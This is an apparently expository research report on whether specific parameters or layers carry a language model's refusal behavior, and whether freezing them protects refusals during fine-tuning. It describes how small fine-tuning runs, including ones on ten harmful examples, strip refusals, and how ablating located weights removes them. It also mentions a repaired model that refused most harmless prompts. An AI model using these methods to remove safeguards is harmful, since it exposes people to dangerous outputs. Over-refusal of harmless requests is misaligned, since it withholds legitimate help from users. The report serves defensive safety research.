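# Testing whether protected parameters carry a language model's safety behavior

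## Safety behavior, fine-tuning, and the idea of protecting part of a model

Developers of chat models train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help committing fraud. Companies and hobbyists often train the same model further on their own data to make it better at a particular task. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed finding the part of the network that produces the refusals and then restricting how fine-tuning can change it.

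Research in this area commonly uses "safety behavior" in a narrow sense, to mean a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Experimenters measure it on a fixed list of test prompts. The located region is the part of the model that a method picks out as the source of that behavior. A protection is any restriction on how fine-tuning may change that region.

### What a model consists of

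A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token using its weights, numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. Most weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular tables that the model uses to turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Output i is the sum, over all inputs j, of the weight Wᵢⱼ times input j. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a prompt, and they change with every prompt.

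Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP module, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both modules contain several weight matrices.

In this report, "neuron" means a whole row or column of a weight matrix, as it does in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a single weight.

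A language model learns to refuse requests late in its training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues text but has no consistent tendency to refuse. They then train it on example requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals (supervised fine-tuning). Next, they usually train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those preferences and scores the first model's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the preferences without this scoring model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists RLHF and DPO as the methods that providers typically apply before release. The result is an aligned model. The same training also teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation,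 which matters to anyone trying to isolate the safety part.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning starts from the aligned weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that makes the answers in the new data more probable. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines the loss L, which training minimizes, as the sum over all examples of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ). This formula has no term that rewards the model for keeping its refusals. Training software lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction, replacing W with W − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.

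Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*, is the common alternative that trains far fewer parameters. It leaves the original d × k matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from about 16.8 million to 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

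In an early demonstration of the damage, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test prompts that got an answer with the worst harmfulness grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The dose is the number of harmful examples in the training data. Fine-tuning on harmless data had a smaller but more troubling effect. One pass over Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers, raised the same share from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

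Later figures are even higher. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. ASR is the share of harmful test prompts on which the model fails to refuse or answers harmfully, depending on the scorer. Guo and colleagues used a judge model to label answers as unsafe, while other groups search for stock refusal phrases. The refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model explicitly declines, is therefore not always 100% minus the ASR.

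The gap between 16.1% and 75.4% can't be attributed to a difference between the two models, because the training settings and the scorers also differed. Guo and colleagues made five passes over their data, with a higher learning rate and much smaller batches (groups of examples per step), and Qi and colleagues had already found that higher rates and smaller batches generally do more harm. The 2026 run also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Performance on ordinary tasks like this is called the model's utility, and any claim about protected safety has to include a utility figure.

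With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the same 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4%, lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8%. The two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the difference in results may not be due to LoRA alone. Still, LoRA limits the weight change without regard to which parameters produce refusals, and it preserved refusals when training used only 100 examples.

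Safety also erodes with other data and models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama and a Mistral model on Alpaca and on Dolly, another general instruction set, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. It also varied with the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of a run. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety after LoRA training on grade-school math problems, though smaller than after training on harmful data.

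Researchers still disagree about why harmless data has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists three possible explanations: safety training may shape little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, it may depend on a sparse set of weights, or the model may revert toward its pretrained state. Fraser and colleagues attribute the effect to the data. When they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, safety fell far less, so unfamiliar content or format seems to cause most of the loss.

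Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens safety because of a few examples whose gradients conflict with it. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict still produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. After a 100-example run, ten refusal examples were enough to bring the ASR back to zero. This would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased whatever the model uses to recognize harmful requests, and they conclude that it disrupts the final steps between recognizing a request as harmful and answering it. If they are right, protecting the part of the model that recognizes harmful requests may not help, because fine-tuning may not damage that part.

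### Ways to locate a region

If refusals depend on a sparse set of weights, researchers can try to find those weights with tools from pruning. Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting weights, which requires a score for how much each weight matters.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to know how much the loss would change if they removed one weight. Trying every weight in turn would take millions of runs. They instead imagined a switch c on each weight, set to 1, and took the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch. By the chain rule this derivative equals the weight times its own gradient, so one backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every weight at once. Wei and colleagues turned the score toward safety by computing the loss on refusals: L(x) = −log p(refusal | harmful prompt) for an example x. Their score is

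I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over x of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L(x)/∂Wᵢⱼ|,

or |W·∇L| for short. Take a weight of 0.5 whose gradient is 0.4 on one example and −0.2 on another. The two products have sizes 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.15. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps effects of opposite sign from cancelling.

The score estimates the effect of removing a weight completely by extrapolating from the effect of a tiny change, so it can be inaccurate for large weights. It also rates each weight separately, so two weights that can substitute for each other may both score low even though the model needs one of them.

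Wanda, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, needs no gradient. Their argument starts from an output with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 0.5. Pruning by size alone would delete w₁. But if x₁ is typically around 20 and x₂ around 1, the first term contributes about 2 and the second only 0.5, so w₂ is the one to delete. The score multiplies the two factors:

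Iᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over all tokens in a sample of text. Wei and colleagues take that sample from refusals and count only the tokens of the answer. No loss appears in the formula. Wanda therefore measures how much a weight moves the output of its own matrix, whether or not that movement has anything to do with refusing. And since |Wᵢⱼ| is the same on any data, a safety list and a utility list made with Wanda will tend to share their large weights.

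Shared weights are a problem for SNIP as well. A model has to understand a request before it can decline it, as Wei and colleagues point out, so weights that serve plain language ability also score high on refusal data. Their answer is a set difference. They compute the scores twice, once on refusals to harmful prompts and once on ordinary instructions from Alpaca with the safety-related entries filtered out. Within each row of each matrix they take the top q% by safety score, Sˢ(q), and the top p% by utility score, Sᵘ(p), and keep

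S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p),

the weights on the first list that are absent from the second.

The experimenter chooses the percentages p and q. Wei and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 90 and reported sparse regions, about 3% of the weights, whose ablation (setting the weights to zero) reduced refusals while preserving much of the model's utility. The method also ranks weights within rows, as Wanda does, which puts the same share of every row on each list. It will therefore label weights as safety weights in nearly every matrix in the network, regardless of where refusals come from.

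Other methods work with larger units, and Li and colleagues review three of them. SafeNeuron removes one row or column at a time, measures how far the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt shifts, and keeps the neurons that rank high on every such prompt. SafeLayer finds the middle layers where activations on harmful and harmless prompts begin to differ, then sets the exact boundaries by scaling those layers and measuring how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. NLSR builds an extra-safe LoRA adapter, reduces its rank, and keeps the largest entries of A and B.

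These methods use units of different sizes, and studies of layers have not settled which depth matters. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the published safety layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as 6 to 12 of 32. Guo and colleagues, working with the closely related Llama-3.1, trace the loss of refusals to the final layers. Both may be right if the model recognizes a harmful request at one depth and acts on that recognition at another. In that case, protecting only one of the two depths would help only if that is the one fine-tuning disrupts.

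A region can also be a subspace, which is a set of directions in which a whole matrix may change. The usual starting point is the alignment difference, Δ_A = W_A − W₀, which is the aligned weights minus the base weights. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies a singular value decomposition, Δ_A = UΣVᵀ, which splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered from largest to smallest. The first k columns of U, written Uₖ, are the leading singular directions, and they span the candidate safety subspace. The matrix Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ picks out the part of any other weight change that lies in that subspace, and I − Pₖ picks out the rest.

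A weakness of this method is that subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights captures every change training made between the two, including those for instruction-following. The leading directions are the ones in which the weights changed most, and these may not be the ones that matter most for refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues partly address this problem by computing a second difference from a base model that they tuned only on safe answers.

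### Ways to protect it

The simplest way to protect chosen weights is to freeze them, which means keeping them at their original values while training the rest. This is easy to do with whole layers. Lee and colleagues describe the best-known example, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the published safety layers and trains the others.

A gradient mask can protect single weights scattered through a matrix. The mask is a matrix M with a 0 at every protected weight and a 1 elsewhere. Training software multiplies the gradient by M entry by entry, so the step becomes −η(M ⊙ ∇L). Under plain gradient descent, this freezes the protected weights. But many optimizers also shrink all weights slightly at each step, so a protected weight can still change unless the software also applies the mask to the finished step.

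LoRA makes it harder to freeze individual weights. It keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a trained update, BA, to them. Each entry of BA depends on a whole row of B and a whole column of A, so freezing one entry of A or B does not fix any single weight of the sum. Experimenters who combine LoRA with freezing therefore tend to freeze whole layers. Lee and colleagues, for example, train adapters only in the layers above a boundary.

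*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies an approximate projection to each layer's whole weight change after LoRA training. For each layer, it subtracts the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get V, then forms the matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the summed squares of all entries of V. It then compares the LoRA update BA with the corrected version C·BA, and uses the corrected version if their similarity falls below a threshold. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. Correcting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a good balance of safety and utility. C is some 250 times faster to compute than the exact projection matrix, but it is not strictly a projection, because it weights some directions more than others and so changes the size of the update as well as its direction.

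Hsu and colleagues keep the part of the update that agrees with the alignment difference. There is an equally good argument for removing that part, since fine-tuning should stay away from the directions that safety training used. Ponkshe and colleagues test both keeping it, PₖΔ, and removing it, (I − Pₖ)Δ, where Δ is the fine-tuning update. Both designs assume that the subspace carries safety, but they treat it in opposite ways. If both preserved refusals, that assumption would be a poor explanation, because the only thing the two designs both do is discard part of the update.

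### A worked example

A matrix with four inputs and four outputs is enough to show the whole procedure. Each cell below contains a made-up safety score followed by a utility score.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 9 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 7 / 2 | 1 / 6 |
| Output 2 | 3 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 1 / 7 | 6 / 5 |
| Output 3 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 7 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| Output 4 | 6 / 2 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 8 / 1 |

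With p and q both set to 50, each row has two weights on each list. In the first row, the safety list holds inputs 1 and 3 and the utility list holds inputs 1 and 4. Removing the inputs on the utility list leaves input 3. The second row leaves input 2. The third row leaves nothing because its two lists are identical. The fourth row keeps both of its safety weights, inputs 1 and 4. The located region is therefore four of the sixteen weights. The weight with the highest safety score, the 9 in the corner, is outside the region because it also matters for ordinary tasks.

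The mask M has a 0 at those four places. Each cell shows the old weight, the step, and the new weight for one step of fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.1. Where the mask applies, the cell shows the step that the weight would have taken without the mask.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.7 held (−0.3) | −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 |
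| Output 2 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.8 held (+0.3) | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Output 3 | −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.0 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 |
| Output 4 | 0.8 held (−0.3) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 | 0.9 held (−0.1) |

Without the mask, the squares of the sixteen steps add up to 0.64, so the whole step has size 0.8. With the mask, they add up to 0.36, so the size is 0.6. The mask holds four particular weights still and also makes the whole step a quarter smaller.

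A quite different mask would have had the same second effect. It would freeze the weights for input 4 in the first row, input 1 in the second, and input 3 in each of the last two. None of these weights is on a safety list, but freezing them instead also leaves a step of size exactly 0.6.

Suppose that after many such steps the masked model still declines most harmful test prompts, while a model trained without a mask does not. The four located weights may produce the refusals, but freezing any four weights, or making each step a quarter smaller, might have worked just as well. An experiment with only two arms (conditions), "located region frozen" and "nothing frozen", cannot distinguish these explanations, so it cannot show whether the protection works because the method chose this region.

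## What a successful protection does and does not show about location

Saying that certain parameters carry a model's safety behavior involves at least five claims. Each claim needs its own experiment, and the same parameters can pass some and fail the rest.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The model needs the region in order to refuse | Refusals survive the region's removal |
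| Specificity | Other abilities do not need the region | Removing the region also ruins ordinary answers |
| Stability | The locating method finds the same region each time | Two sets of harmful prompts lead to regions that barely overlap |
| Protection | Shielding the region preserves refusals during fine-tuning | Refusals disappear even though the region has not changed |
| Location | Shielding an equally large region elsewhere does not work as well | A region chosen at random works as well |

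Parameters can be necessary for refusal without being a safety region. For example, deleting a language model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, would end all refusals because the model could no longer process the request. To rule out cases like this, experimenters have to measure utility as well as the refusal rate after the removal.

Protecting a region can also fail to preserve refusals even when the region matters for them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, then replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the original model. This restored refusals if the layer was deep enough. The layers up to that depth therefore looked like a good region to protect, but freezing them did not preserve refusals when the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, because fine-tuning changed later layers instead.

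Protecting a region can also preserve refusals when the original model does not use that region to refuse. Suppose layer 20 of some model contributes nothing to refusals, but fine-tuning would make its most damaging changes there. Freezing layer 20 would then preserve refusals better than freezing another layer. The protection and location claims would both be true of layer 20, but the necessity claim would be false. Even a protection that outperforms every control shows only that the region matters to the damage. Ablation is needed to test whether the original model uses that region to refuse.

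### Other explanations for a gain

As in the worked example, a protection might succeed only because fewer parameters can change, or because the total weight change is smaller. It might also succeed because the model learns less of the new task.

Weight changes can get larger as the number of trainable parameters falls. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares LoRA with full training for making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B safer. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, yet it produced larger weight changes in most layers. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect with freezing. As they froze more of Llama-3.1-8B, the total change fell to 0.55 times its size with nothing frozen, but the average change per trainable module rose to 1.57 times its earlier size, which partly made up for the restriction.

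There is some disagreement about how much the size of a weight change matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* argues that size alone can't isolate the loss of safety, because fine-tuning on harmless data erodes safety by gradually moving the parameters in particular dangerous directions. This is a good reason to measure direction, but a protection may still succeed because it makes the weight change smaller. Scaling down the whole change also shrinks any part of it that points in a dangerous direction.

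Reduced learning is the easiest of these explanations to overlook. A protection that blocked all training would preserve every refusal but be useless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues in its title for judging safety results alongside capability. Lee and colleagues checked whether the model still learned when the training data was 5% harmful. With the lower layers frozen, its loss on unseen examples of the new task fell from 1.942 to between 1.52 and 1.56, so it did learn. To show that freezing did not reduce learning, they would also need the loss of an unfrozen model trained on the same data.

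Not every kind of restraint works well. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) includes an arm with a KL penalty, which discourages the fine-tuned model's output probabilities from drifting away from the original ones. On Qwen2.5, the average ASR was 33.5% with this penalty and 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting training examples by the size of their gradients lowered it to 10.2%. General restraint could explain a gain, but an experimenter has to test that explanation in each case.

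### Splitting the gain in two

The way to test it is to add a matched control, which is an arm that protects an equally large region chosen at random or placed elsewhere. Let R be the refusal rate after fine-tuning. The gain from the protection then splits into two parts:

R(located) − R(unprotected) = [R(matched) − R(unprotected)] + [R(located) − R(matched)].

The first bracket is the general part of the gain, which comes from freezing that many parameters anywhere. The other bracket is the location-specific part. Dividing it by the whole gain gives the location-specific share:

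share = [R(located) − R(matched)] / [R(located) − R(unprotected)].

For an outcome where lower is better, such as ASR, each subtraction runs the other way.

R(matched) cancels out, so the equation holds for any three numbers, and the result is only as reliable as the control. If the protection helped, a share near 1 means that freezing the control region did almost nothing, and a share near 0 means that freezing the control region worked about as well as freezing the located region. The share is negative if freezing the control region worked better, and above 1 if it left the model with fewer refusals than no protection. When the whole gain is close to zero, the share is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers, and the two parts are more informative separately.

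Even when both arms freeze the same number of parameters, the "location-specific" effect can include an effect of the size of the weight change. If fine-tuning would have changed the located region a lot and the control region very little, freezing the located region removes more of the total weight change. Separating the two effects requires another arm, norm-matched shrinkage, which freezes nothing and scales the finished weight change down to the size that the protection leaves.

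A full experiment therefore needs several arms, and each pair of them answers a different question.

| Arms to compare | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Original aligned model and unprotected fine-tuning | The damage that a protection could prevent |
| Unprotected fine-tuning and matched control | The effect of freezing that many parameters anywhere |
| Matched control and located region frozen | The effect of choosing this region, at an equal parameter count |
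| Norm-matched shrinkage and located region frozen | The effect of where the change goes, at an equal total size |
| Unprotected fine-tuning stopped early and located region frozen | The effect beyond reduced learning, if both arms do equally well on the new task |
| Located region removed and equally large region removed | Whether refusals depend on this region more than on others |

The last pair requires no fine-tuning. It tests necessity, and it also tests specificity if a utility score is included. Testing stability requires no extra arm, only repeating the localization on other prompts.

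### Facts that researchers can edit almost anywhere

Research on editing facts in language models shows why the controls matter. Such an edit alters a few weights so that the model gives a new answer, for example that Paris is in Italy. ROME, a well-known editing method, alters a single matrix in one MLP module. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it edits layer 6 by default because causal tracing, a method for locating facts, had pointed on average to the early and middle layers.

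In causal tracing, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands, and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". In one example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, the experimenter repeats the noisy run, restores the saved activations at a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. Layers where much of it returns seem to hold the fact.

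Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. Edits at layer 6 were no more successful for the facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

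The average edit achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Success varied little from fact to fact, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the bad results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with other measures of success, another model and other editing methods. They also designed an editing task as close to causal tracing as possible, in which the edited model had to give the right answer to the noisy prompt. Even in that task, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

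The success rate is probably the more telling result, because edits worked at nearly every depth, including layers where the fact did not seem to be located. Someone who had edited only layer 6 would have seen 99% success and could easily have taken it as proof that the facts were there.

According to Hase and colleagues, researchers can still use causal tracing to study where a model carries a fact, but where a change works best is a separate question. Because of this distinction, a model may still produce refusals in a region even if freezing that region does not preserve them.

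### When a random control is not enough

Hase and colleagues compared layers but did not compare a located set of components with a random set of the same size. Wang and Veitch made that comparison in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), and their first result favored the located set.

They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, inference-time intervention, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They then shifted the output of those heads by a fixed amount, in the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, which made the model's answers more truthful. They repeated the shift 16 times with 16 random heads each time, and the selected heads improved truthfulness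 much more (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most researchers would accept that as good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

But the shift came from the same activations that had selected the heads. In a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the direction between them is mostly noise, so the intervention was bound to be weak there. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the fixed shift with a trained one. They used a form of LoRA that could affect only a given set of heads, and trained it on preference pairs of true and false answers to find the best possible edit. The 16 located heads then did about as well as training across all the heads. So did many of the random sets, including some that had hardly any effect in the first comparison.

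They then tried single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five worked as well as the full training, and the classifier had not been accurate on any of those five. The located heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide little or no evidence that a location encodes the behavior. They accept that "localized" may have useful meanings between "an edit here works" and "only an edit here works", but they see none that would fit a location that does no better than a random one.

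This result doesn't carry over completely to freezing, because an experimenter who edits a model searches for a change that produces some behavior, whereas a freeze only rules changes out. But fine-tuning is also a search, over all the parameters that remain free. If editing any one of many heads can make a model more truthful, changing any one of many places may be enough to switch off its refusals. That would explain why a protection can fail even when it covers the right region. It would not explain why a protection succeeds, for which the restraint explanations are more plausible.

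Wang and Veitch's first control failed because the intervention suited the located heads better than the random ones. A protection experiment can have the same problem if the experimenter tunes the learning rate for the located arm and reuses it for the control.

### Tests where the experimenter chose the location

In all these experiments, nobody knows where the model keeps a fact or a behavior, so a poor result may only mean that the locating method picked the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the place themselves. They studied unlearning, which is training that makes a model forget particular information.

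Researchers taught language models a set of invented facts by training only a random 10% of the columns or rows that hold the MLP modules' output vectors. They then made the models forget the facts by training either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across two models and four unlearning methods, training the original vectors had no significant advantage (every p-value was above 0.3). With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, the score that combines forgetting with keeping other knowledge was 0.619 for the original vectors and 0.625 for the other set. Five runs per condition could miss a small effect, but the differences were small and went in both directions.

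Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also put invented facts in known places. Their locating score was 0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Training a LoRA adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36, so the best choice hardly depended on where the fact was stored.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable view of location in *LACUNA*. They trained the personal details of invented people into known weights of two OLMo models, then restricted unlearning to exactly those weights. For email addresses, this worked about as well as the best existing method, SimNPO, which showed almost no preference for those weights. But after further fine-tuning on other personal data, the model with restricted unlearning leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. SimNPO resisted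 this leakage equally well for phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

This suggests that location may affect how long a change lasts more than whether it works at first. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test this. But the main comparison in *LACUNA* is between methods with different training objectives. It doesn't include the same objective applied to a random set of weights of the same size, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from updating the right location or from making a small, restricted update.

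### Evidence that the choice of components matters

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) included the random arm in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that locating methods such as causal tracing fail because they rely only on a model's final output, and so tend to pick components that turn a fact into an answer. They instead look for the components that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, then selected the MLP modules in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest.

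One experiment trained models to forget which athletes play basketball. The training used a sentence-completion prompt, and the main test used multiple-choice questions to check whether the models could still recall the facts in another format. The located, causal-tracing, attribution-patching and random arms all trained the same number of parameters. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

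| Components trained | Accuracy on forgotten facts, original format | Accuracy on forgotten facts, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup modules | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| All MLP modules | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 |

The random arm is a poor comparison, so the gap between 0.110 and 0.822 is weaker evidence for location than it looks. That arm still answered correctly on 95% of the facts in the original format. It had barely unlearned anything, so it's not surprising that it also answered correctly in multiple choice. Its learning rate came from a search on the causal-tracing arm and may not have suited the random arm.

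Attribution patching is a better comparison because that arm trained the same number of parameters. Forgetting was complete in the original format, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was still 77%. So, at least in this task, the choice of components affected how far the forgetting spread, and parameter count can't explain the difference. The advantage over training the whole model was much smaller, at 0.110 against 0.196.

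Guo, Syed and colleagues also retrained edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half returned. As much as 63% came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup modules. But on this test, edits to randomly chosen components were competitive with edits to the fact-lookup modules. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that some locating methods choose better components than others more strongly than the claim that the best method beats chance on every measure.

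Papers on safety training have made similar comparisons. *SafeEvo* (2026) identifies a circuit, or connected set of components, as producing refusals and trains only the parameters in it. The control trains the same number of randomly chosen parameters. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR was 5.48% with the circuit and 20.28% with the random parameters, and the circuit also did better on Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. *One Anchor for All* (2026) works with models that handle both images and text, and trains only the neurons it locates, which make up 0.03% of the parameters. Its control trains randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer as the located set. In two test conditions on Gemma, the ASR was 4.92% and 5.63% with the located neurons, compared with 17.74% and 14.53% with the random ones. Neither the number of neurons trained nor their depth in the model can explain this gap, since both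 were matched.

These are real location effects, but they concern where to add safety behavior. A region that learns refusals easily is a good place to train, but later fine-tuning might still undo those refusals by changing parameters outside it. To test this, experimenters would have to freeze the region, fine-tune everything else, and compare the result with that of freezing an equally large region elsewhere.

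## Choosing outcome measures and enough runs to tell the arms apart

Comparing two arms means subtracting one score from the other, so scoring mistakes that are equally common in both mostly cancel. But protecting part of a model can change the kind of answer it writes, and the scorer may then make more mistakes in one arm than in the other. If it does, the scores show a gain or a loss even if both models refuse equally often.

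### Refusals and safe answers

Lee and colleagues scored their models' answers in two ways. A phrase search counted an answer as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained wording such as "I can't" or "I apologize" and the text was coherent. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The two results conflicted for 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts (10.6%). Llama-Guard rated 8,917 of these answers safe although they contained no refusal phrase, and the other 736 unsafe although they contained one.

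The conflicts were much more common in some arms than in others. After unprotected fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 131 of 1,800 answers (7%) were safe but not refusals. With the located layers frozen, the number was 535 (30%). Nearly all of these were fluent, and two-thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program that steals company data, one model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical."

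The result therefore depends on the scorer. Freezing the located layers preserved almost no refusals when they were counted by phrase search. Yet it made all six models less harmful according to Llama-Guard, while freezing the same number of layers elsewhere had little effect on that measure. A company that hosts fine-tuned models would probably care more about the Llama-Guard result, since an answer that only comments on the request doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The phrase search more directly tests the claim that the located layers carry the trained tendency to decline. Lee and colleagues report both measures and never calculate one from the other, which seems right.

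*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists three kinds of answer that simple rules such as phrase searches can't handle: soft refusals, partial help, and answers that open with a warning and then comply. A model stuck in a loop can also repeat a refusal phrase over and over, so a control that breaks the model can look like one that preserves its safety. Lee and colleagues found 1,273 such broken answers among 28,417 that had counted as refusals, and 90% of the broken answers came from a single control condition.

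Classifiers can make the opposite mistake. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. It then gave similar answers to harmful requests, and Llama-Guard labeled many of them unsafe. After ordinary LoRA training on these questions, the most accurate version had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, compared with 4.5% for the safest version with Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA also made the answers more coherent on this task, so part of that reduction may only mean that the model could write sentences again. The study recommends always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, next to the safety score.

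The choice of test prompts can also change the result. In the same study, a Llama model trained on school math was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Experimenters should settle on the prompts and the scorer before they see any results, and use the same ones in every arm.

### Harmless prompts and ordinary tasks

Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to repair a damaged Qwen model by adding the original model's "refusal direction", a pattern of activations associated with refusing, to its activations. The best repair raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 98%, close to the original model's 99%. But the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none.

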